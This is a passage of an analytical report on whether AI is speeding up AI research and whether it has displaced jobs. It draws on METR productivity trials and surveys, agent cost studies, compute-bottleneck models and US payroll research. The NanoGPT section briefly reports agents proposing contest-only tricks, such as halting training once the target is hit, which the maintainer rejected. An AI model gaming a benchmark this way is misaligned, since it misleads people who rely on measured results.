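The calibration depends heavily on the fourfold uplift, so that figure is worth comparing with other evidence. The best-known trial found no uplift. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer (METR, 2026). The developers had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

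Those results are now out of date because the tools have improved so much, but METR has struggled to replace them. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before and 4 per cent less among the newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

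METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work, since the work that AI speeds up most may hardly matter to a project. It asked about value in several ways, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would need as a replacement. The median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed.

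On one of the value questions, the typical respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trend is more believable than the levels. The response rate to METR's emails was only about 2 per cent. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

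The fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people at Anthropic, reported in the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's staff had better tools than most of METR's respondents and probably more practice with them, so their true gain may have been larger. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and METR thinks companies that ask about productivity tend to get answers about speed. If the true gain had been twofold, the 9 per cent in the calibration would fall to about 4 per cent.

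### What agents can find without people

Surveys and trials measure what people achieve with AI help, while a cost study by METR (2026) tested what agents could contribute on their own. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. The contest is tiny compared with real model training, but at least one idea from it, a training method called Muon, has since been used to train large commercial models.

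METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two of the most successful contributors described how long their records had taken, and METR used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other records. A 1 per cent speedup took roughly 16 hours, most of which went on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

Six models then worked alone from record number 78, with up to $10,000 each for the AI and its experiments. METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would have achieved the same speedup. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000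 of human work would have produced a 4 per cent speedup.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He rejected tricks that worked only in the contest, such as stopping the training run as soon as it reached the target.

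The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for a 1 per cent speedup, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, though METR doubts that a less wasteful setup would have raised the largest speedup they could reach. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also left out people and agents working together, which is how AI companies do most of their research.

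Cunningham and Shetty (2026) had already proposed an explanation for results like these in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. A person can reach every apple on a tree, while a robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches. Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low, and a person picks half of whatever is left each month. The robot picks the 40 low apples in a day, while the person would have needed about three weeks to pick that many. After that, the robot has nothing left to pick. The person picks half of the remaining 60 over the next month, the same proportional rate as before.

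In the general version, λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and *h* and *a* are the efforts of the person and the robot, each multiplied by picking speed. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−*h*−*a*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*h*).

The robot's effort, *a*, affects only the low apples. However large *a* gets, the high apples, (1 − λ)e^(−*h*), are still there. So a company can't replace its researchers by running more agents, even though the agents pay for themselves.

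In most models of AI research, better AI raises the rate of progress and the rate stays higher. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents causes a jump, after which progress returns to the human pace until the next generation arrives. If companies release models often enough, the jumps could look like steady acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration is still possible, but only if each generation's discoveries improve the next generation by more than the previous generation's did. That depends on how many easy discoveries remain.

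The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days. It found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of 11 per cent, and he called them real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that what agents could find by March 2026 was equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work.

The NanoGPT results fit the apple-picking model less well. The older AI systems stopped making progress early, as that model predicts, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding small gains after spending thousands of dollars. The apple-picking model also leaves out the help AI gives researchers and the possibility that a human discovery puts new improvements within AI's reach. It describes agents working alone in early 2026 well, but is less useful for estimating how fast a whole company makes progress.

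### The compute bottleneck

Even researchers who could find every good idea would need chips to test them. Whether a shortage of chips would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, extra researchers add less and less, and progress approaches a limit set by the supply of chips.

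The usual formula, in a version that gives labour (*L*) and computing power (*K*) equal weight, is

research output = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose σ is 0.7 and *K* and *L* both start at 1, so that output is 1. Automation then makes research labour unlimited while the number of chips stays the same. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is about −0.43, so the labour part shrinks to zero as *L* grows. What remains is ½ raised to the power −2.33, which is about 5. An infinite number of researchers would produce only five times as much research.

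The table gives research output for other values, with computing power fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.7, lowering the weight on computing power from a half to a quarter raises the ceiling from 5 to about 25. Even a fivefold increase would be dramatic, since a company could at first do five years of research in one. But this kind of bottleneck prevents research from continuing to accelerate without more chips. In the core feedback loop, research effort would respond less and less to further gains in capability.

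In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so if the two are easy to substitute, companies should have moved heavily towards computing power. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58, well above 1, which would mean no ceiling.

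Their other approach counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more chips, so the price of a near-full-scale experiment has risen faster than wages even though computing power has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as expected if researchers can do little without experiments. This approach gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

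The two estimates imply opposite futures, and the data are too poor to show which is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

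The NanoGPT contributors offer a small piece of evidence on the other side. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR that ideas had been the bottleneck, not computing power. But their training runs take minutes, while a new method for a leading model may need millions of dollars' worth of computing power to show that it works.

A direct experiment would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers might not reveal much about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises output by 38 per cent if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, a difference too small for a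 manager to judge. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better, since the table shows output rising to 2.4 times its original level at the lower elasticity and 4.3 times at the higher one.

People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology both gets more AI work out of each chip and shrinks the set of tasks that need a person. Getting more AI work from each chip brings diminishing returns if the set of human tasks doesn't shrink too. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so even favourable results would not rule out that obstacle.

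### The pace of progress at Anthropic

These methods all try to infer the speed of progress from its causes. Another approach is to measure how fast models improve and then ask why. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Newer evidence suggests otherwise. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

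METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more.

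Algorithmic progress may have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9. If half of the earlier improvement came from bigger training runs, and that half didn't speed up, the half from better algorithms must have become 2.8 times as fast to produce the overall 1.9-fold speedup.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's team had some disagreements and that the finding concerns well-specified tasks. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised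 the company's own analysis within weeks.

The report is still the strongest evidence that AI has made AI research faster, since it measures results and an outside organisation had access to the data. It doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining. One year of faster progress could be a temporary burst, or a series of easy improvements that new models had only just become able to make. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck ahead, but the definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires staff and chips to stay fixed, and Anthropic's did not during the year.

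Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured acceleration of 1.9. Both figures could be roughly right. Multiplying labour by 12 while computing power stays fixed yields only about 2.5 times the research, assuming the two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. The staff were also rating the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year.

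The same answers bear on the 15 per cent threshold. The twelvefold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled, the gain would exceed 15 per cent per ECI point as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If people account for only a third of research effort, the newer model would have to score within 1.5 points of Mythos 5.

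## Measuring how many jobs AI has displaced

Too few people work in AI research for national employment statistics to show whether AI has replaced them. The statistics are also poor at showing how AI has affected other jobs, and economists disagree about how much of the weak hiring of young people is due to AI.

### What the statistics could detect

The US labour force had 170.5 million people in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. The smallest change that the published unemployment rate can show, 0.1 percentage points, therefore represents about 170,500 people.

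If the leading AI companies dismissed all their research staff, assumed here to total 30,000, and none found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. The total would have to be nearly six times as large to add 0.1 points. The monthly count of jobs on company payrolls wouldn't clearly show the loss either. In its November report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, more than twice the assumed research workforce. This was a routine correction, mostly because more employers had sent in their figures and the seasonal adjustments had changed.

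AI companies that automate their research might not dismiss anyone. Headcount at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while research automation also increased. When AI makes each researcher more productive, a company may want more researchers, as long as some of the work still needs people. Growing staff numbers are therefore weak evidence that AI is doing little of the research.

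### Employment in late 2026

The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.1 per cent in October. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, after adding 144,000 in October and 3,000 in September. The share of adults in the labour force was 61.8 per cent, which puts the employment-to-population ratio at about 59.3 per cent. That ratio was 59.2 per cent in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

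Unemployment fell partly because 178,000 people left the labour force that month. If AI had pushed many of them out, the number of people who want a job but have stopped looking should have risen, but it fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4% as workers leave* (2026) points instead to retirements and the crackdown on immigration. Some economists think that with fewer people competing for work, the country could add almost no jobs and still keep unemployment steady. This makes slow job growth hard to interpret. Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, but some of the difference is due to a shortage of new workers rather than weaker demand for them.

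The biggest job losses in November were in hotels, restaurants and bars, followed by transport and warehousing. Language models can do little of that work. Investment in AI has also led to some of the recent hiring in factories and construction, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such hiring can hide losses among office workers in the national totals, so economists compare occupations instead.

### The payroll study

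The most detailed comparison, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million US workers in total. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It is large enough to divide by age and occupation at once, whereas household surveys reach too few people to give reliable figures for groups as narrow as 23-year-old bookkeepers.

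They measure each occupation's exposure to AI using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each task in the standard US database of jobs. They combine the ratings for each occupation and sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Then they compare how employment has changed in each group since November 2022.

By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the other groups. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a gap of 15 per cent.

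Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers already in exposed jobs mostly kept them, since the rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

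Two further results suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly work with the model. In the most exposed occupations, young workers' employment also fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most.

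### What a relative gap shows about total jobs

A gap of 19 per cent can arise partly because young people choose one occupation over another, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of jobs have gone. For example, if programming and electrical work would each have employed 100 young people, but ten of the would-be programmers train as electricians instead, there will be 90 programmers and 110 electricians. The gap is then 18 per cent, although total employment is unchanged.

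In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations replaced most of the jobs that 22- to 25-year-olds lost in the most exposed ones. The two most exposed groups of occupations had employed 57 per cent of these young workers, so an 11 per cent fall there eliminated about 6 per cent of the age group's jobs. With the growth elsewhere, the age group's total employment ended up 1.9 per cent lower. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period.

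Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Treating exposure as a forecast of job losses would have wrongly predicted a fall. Exposure scores do not account for the extra customers that cheaper work can attract.

### How solid the gap is

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gap again while adjusting for some of these differences. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

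| Difference adjusted for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Scope for working from home | 15% |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9% |
| All three | 8%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether the smaller figure is more accurate. It is if young graduates have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at work that people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of the reason AI affects these jobs, and adjusting for it would then remove some of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

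The pandemic also complicates the measurement. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people could do office jobs from home, so some later decline was likely. Relative to less exposed occupations, they gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss brought them back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. A return to normal can't explain the other 17 points, which were lost later.

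The gap may also be smaller among employers that don't use ADP. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, showed a gap of 2 per cent between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the comparable figure from ADP was 13 per cent. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 per cent. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that difference.

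Government employment records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that in the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. This was mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The decline is therefore unlikely to be limited to ADP's customers. But its timing makes it harder to attribute to AI, because Tucker describes the drop in hiring as immediate, and few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that quickly.

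### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) base their main objection in *Looking for the Ladder* on that timing. For software engineers and customer service staff, the original payroll study's two example occupations, almost half of the decline had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT into their software in March of that year, and didn't release its version for large firms until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

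Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the fall in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI to the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022. These advertisements peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. About 38 per cent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, industries that suffer when borrowing gets expensive. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI to businesses and has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the same data on job advertisements can check the dates.

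They also explain why a general hiring freeze would hurt the youngest workers most. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and all hiring stops for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25 per cent, from 4,000 to 3,000, although nobody has lost a job. Older age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. In the job advertisements, openings for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel, as they would if firms had cut back on hiring at all levels.

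Ageing alone can't produce a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, because young people grow older at the same speed in both. Hiring must have slowed more in the exposed ones, and Iscenko and Curto Millet think interest rates are the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their estimate barely changes when they adjust for interest rates. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, which weakens the reply, and they acknowledge that it may fit office work badly.

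Their better argument is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. But they have also changed their minds about when AI began to matter, saying in a February 2026 follow-up that its effects might have started at any time from 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). Interest rates are the more plausible cause of the early decline, and AI is a stronger candidate for what came later. Separating the two may soon get harder again, because in early December 2026 most observers expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

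### Remote work

Working from home could also explain why the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, because many firms never went back to the office full time. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work makes beginners less attractive to hire. Managers find it harder to supervise people they rarely see, and new staff learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones language models can help with. The correlation between occupations' rankings by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

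Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, taken from people's CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI and remote work each seemed to account for the decline in junior hiring. By 2025, the share of new hires who were juniors had fallen by about five percentage points more in occupations with exposure well above average than in those well below it. When Lambert and Schindler included both factors in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero.

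Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. If the AI scores are less accurate than the remote work scores, the calculation could attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also found the same decline among firms that had actually offered remote work in their job advertisements in 2021 and 2022, compared with similar firms that had not.

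Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's data, and exposure to AI still predicted a lower share of juniors among new hires. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because the teams identify junior workers differently. The payroll records give age, while Lambert and Schindler infer seniority from the job and the person's career history. The disagreement will remain unresolved until someone applies both definitions to the same workers.

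Other economists also favour remote work as an explanation. David Deming of Harvard said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT. The article also describes a New York Fed analysis that linked unemployment among young graduates to remote jobs and not to AI. Lambert and Schindler make no claim about AI's effects since 2025 or about total employment, so their result is compatible with larger effects from the much better models of 2026.

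### The graduates of 2026

Fairlie and Wu looked for those newer effects in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI to affect new graduates, and that any effect should be easiest to see in summer, when graduates look for their first jobs. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees.

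Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Fairlie and Wu then added people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

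This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because the underlying government survey interviews few recent graduates in any one occupation. It also counts graduates who settle for work in a café as employed. According to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, while 5.6 per cent were unemployed.

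Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same government survey and reached a less reassuring result. Unemployment among graduates whose last job was in a more exposed occupation rose by about half a percentage point. But the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in exposed occupations also rose, so firms seem to have been both losing and hiring graduates faster. The fall in employment was among young workers without degrees, who hold many of the exposed office jobs. These results fit poorly with the idea that AI mainly threatens new graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

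### Other countries and firms' own reports

Evidence from Denmark avoids one weakness of the US studies, which mostly infer AI use from a person's occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, then linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. Chandar (2025) reports in *AI and Labor Markets* that entry-level hiring did not differ between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that employment of young workers had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States, so the Danish decline needs some other explanation. However, the Danish records used for the main estimates end in 2024, before AI agents became common.

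Chandar also describes a UK study by Klein Teeselink, which found that entry-level hiring had fallen significantly in firms and occupations exposed to AI. Like the US payroll study, it relies on exposure scores, and remote work could distort its results in the same way. The evidence for the euro area is only suggestive. *The Capability Transfer* gives a youth unemployment rate of 15.1 per cent for early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above the 2023 average, and quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence doesn't yet support attributing the pattern to AI or remote work.

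*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed firms directly. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, many firms used AI but few said that it had affected employment. Such answers rule out a general collapse in employment, but not large losses. If all firms were the same size, and one in ten had cut a tenth of its staff while the rest reported no effect, total employment would be 1 per cent lower, which in the United States is about 1.6 million jobs. When AI leads a firm not to advertise a vacancy, its executives may also not think of that as an effect on employment.

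### Layoffs and people who were never hired

When a company attributes layoffs to AI, the claim is hard to check. A firm that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Companies that have replaced staff with software may also avoid saying so, to prevent bad publicity. Better evidence would be that AI now does the work of the people who left, and that the company hasn't hired others elsewhere to do it.

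The payroll records show no wave of dismissals in exposed occupations, at least among young workers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Claims data also miss the group that seems to have been hit hardest, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance.

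The main US household survey has a similar gap, because it assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A programmer who loses her job counts towards unemployment among programmers, but a graduate who applies for fifty programming jobs and gets none does not. If the graduate has been working in a shop and loses that job, she counts as an unemployed shop worker. A firm could stop hiring junior programmers without adding anyone to unemployment among programmers, which is why the payroll study counts jobs instead.

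### A rough count

Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs AI has displaced, but the payroll study gives an idea of how large the number could be. If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had grown by 10 per cent instead of falling by 11, they would hold 21 more jobs for every 100 they held there in November 2022. Those occupations employed 57 per cent of young workers, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. The shortfall is therefore at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which would be about two million jobs if the whole country were like the sample.

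Two million is almost certainly too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, partly because ADP's customers have more exposed jobs than the average firm. The calculation also treats the entire gap as an effect of AI and counts people who took other work. Adjusting for education would halve the figure to about one million. If the national gap is a sixth of the gap in ADP's data, as it appeared to be in the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, about 330,000 jobs are missing. If remote work and interest rates explain the whole gap, AI has displaced almost no one.

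If all two million people had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 1.2 percentage points higher than without AI. If they had all stopped looking for work instead, the employment-to-population ratio would be about 0.7 percentage points lower. Neither would amount to broad job loss, and the employment-to-population ratio is almost the same as it was five years ago.

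## Deciding whether AI that can do AI research could do most other jobs

AI had caused no broad job loss by late 2026, but it hadn't taken over AI research either, so either could still come first. Which does depends partly on how similar AI research is to other work. If AI research takes the same skills as running a payroll department or planning a marketing campaign, a system that could do the research could already do most other office jobs. If it takes a narrower set of skills, AI could master it and still be bad at ordinary work.

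### The case that other jobs will go first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research takes a very wide range of skills. Scientists form hypotheses, analyse data, write code and do mathematics, but they also operate complicated software, coordinate with colleagues, keep projects on course for months and handle equipment. People expect AI to automate science before everything else because current models are good at the abstract reasoning tasks, which look like the whole job from a distance. Erdil and Barnett think that by the time AI can do the other tasks well, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine and displaced workers on a large scale in many industries.

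They tested the idea on medical scientists, whose job the standard US database divides into 14 tasks. They judged that a system could do six of these with language, logic and mathematics alone, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and planning studies of disease. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The six make up 43 per cent of the tasks by number and 40 per cent when weighted by the database's importance scores.

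Erdil and Barnett call these labels guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they counted teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning but didn't count planning a study that way. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. Again, much of the work required more than reasoning.

### The economic value of research

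Erdil and Barnett also estimate that research and development (R&D) has produced only about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D, and a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens implies that public R&D added about as much. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment and other capital. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

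These figures support the claim in the article's title, that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, but they don't show which work AI will take over first. Suppose a town's office workers earn $50 million a year in total and its AI researchers earn $5 million. Automating the office work would be worth ten times as much as automating the research. But if AI could do the research in 2028 and the office work only in 2032, the researchers would still lose their jobs first.

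Companies build what is profitable, so the value of automating each kind of work could influence which is automated first. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary work, partly because a firm that pays for R&D captures only some of the benefit. But an average for the whole economy is a poor guide to an AI company's own research, because the company can use the results directly in its next model. Researchers are also expensive. If an AI worker costs $100 an hour to run, a company saves money by replacing a researcher who costs $300 an hour but loses money by replacing a clerk who costs $30.

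### How AI research differs from medical research

Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research. Several of the eight tasks that need more than reasoning involve toxic materials, tissue or laboratory equipment. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, mostly by writing code and typing commands. Physical work is a serious obstacle only if making chips counts as AI research.

Erdil and Barnett have a better case on planning, teamwork and long projects. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but gave up on good ideas too early. That problem can arise in any industry, and more skill at mathematics or coding would probably not have fixed it.

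The prediction also compares AI taking over all research with AI taking over only a large share of other work. Suppose AI learned research tasks and office tasks at the same speed, a tenth of each every year. After six years it could do 60 per cent of both, which is a large share of office tasks, but it would need four more years to do all of the research, even though neither kind of work was easier. The claim that AI research will be automated first concerns most AI research, which is easier to achieve than all of it.

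When Erdil and Barnett discuss AI research specifically, they mainly address its speed, arguing that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit any acceleration. Even if AI became able to do other jobs first, people would keep those jobs until their employers adopted AI, which could take years.

### Why AI companies may automate their own research first

Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* (discussed in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), expects AI research to be automated before other remote work, meaning jobs that people can do entirely by computer. He expects AI companies to try to automate their own research first, and points out that they have more data and expertise for it than for other fields. He was responding to Erdil (2025), who put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*.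 Erdil argued that AI research would not be much easier to automate than other remote work because real workplaces are messy, and Lifland basically agreed with that argument in an online comment.

Companies have made automating research a goal, and OpenAI has set a deadline for it. They are also developing AI for office work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's training included work aimed specifically at professional settings.

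The advantage in data and expertise is clearer. An AI company has records of its researchers' code and experiments, and often of their discussions about why an experiment failed. It would need permission to get similar records from an insurer or a hospital, and probably help understanding them. Its staff can also tell whether an agent has done good research, but few could tell whether it had handled an insurance claim properly.

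Some results in AI research are also easy to check automatically. If an agent changes a training program, a test run can show whether the program got faster, so the agent can be useful even if most of its changes fail. Andrej Karpathy's agent could discard hundreds of useless changes and keep the few that helped. That many errors would be unacceptable from an accounts clerk processing invoices.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how much ease of verification matters in software engineering (SWE). It uses the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon seems to be about 20 times as long on easy-to-verify software tasks as on METR's standard set of tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long.

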